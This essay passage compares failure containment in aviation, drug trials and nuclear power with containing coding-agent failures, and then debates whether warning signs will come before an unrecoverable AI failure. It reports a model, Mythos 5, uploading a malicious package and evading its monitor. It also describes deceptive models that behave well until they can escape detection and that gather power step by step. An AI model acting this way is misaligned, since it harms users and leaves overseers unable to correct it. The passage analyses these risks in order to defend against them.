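### Confining the damage

Aviation, medicine and nuclear power also face irreversible harm, and none of them has a mentor who always knows the safe action. They usually respond by keeping each failure small compared with the whole. A plane crash can kill everyone on board, but investigators can recover the flight recorders and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Each flight is something like an episode for the industry, which survives a crash and can learn from it.

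Drug trials deliberately limit the harm an error can do by starting with a few volunteers. In London in 2006, six men received the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412 in quick succession, and all six suffered organ failure. They survived, and European regulators later recommended leaving time between the first doses. Waiting could have limited the harm to one person, though it would not have made the drug safer.

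Nuclear power comes closer to the limits of this approach. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the reactor core melted, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl's reactor had no comparable building, and fallout from its 1986 accident spread across much of Europe.

Developers can confine many failures of a coding agent in the same way. Backups let them restore deleted data after a delay, restricted permissions limit how much one copy can reach, and a gradual release limits how many users a new fault affects. These measures give developers the resets that learning theory assumes. They work less well against leaked information and software that spreads by itself, such as the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded. They also help little if all copies fail at once.

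### Will there be a warning?

People disagree about whether developers will see smaller failures before one they can't recover from. Optimists think they already have. The deleted projects and the break-ins during tests did limited damage, and the companies investigated and explained what went wrong. If large failures are rare versions of common small ones, many warnings should come first. For example, if one failure in a thousand is unrecoverable, there is a 90% chance of seeing at least 100 recoverable failures before the first unrecoverable one.

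A reader's comment under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that people don't have to fall into a trap to learn about it. Animals evolved a fear of cliffs through many deaths, but scientists can form a theory that predicts a danger and test the theory's harmless predictions instead. Nobody needs to fight a nuclear war to learn that it would be a disaster. By the same reasoning, researchers could study dangerous behaviour in weak models or in sealed environments. This works only if the weak models' behaviour has the same causes as that of strong models.

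The pessimistic view is that the decisive failure may have a cause that produces no small failures beforehand. A model that behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving would pass through every stage of a gradual release, and the absence of incidents would encourage its developer to give it more access. The harm could also build up from steps that look acceptable. According to the specification in *SIGMA*, individual acquisitions of power or resources might not look dangerous, even if together they leave nobody able to correct the system.

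Warnings also help only if people notice them and respond well. Anthropic's monitor missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident. If a developer trains a model until the monitor stops raising alarms, the model may have become safer, or it may only have become better at avoiding the monitor.

For ordinary faults, the optimists seem to have the better argument. The junction error didn't depend on how much power the agent had, so it was likely to show up while the damage was still limited. A model that plans will act too early, fail and provide a warning if it overestimates its chances, but it may not if it judges them accurately. A developer can't tell from a record without incidents which kind of model it has, or whether the model is planning anything at all. This is a reason to decide before release which actions no copy may take alone, such as publishing private data or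 widening its own permissions.
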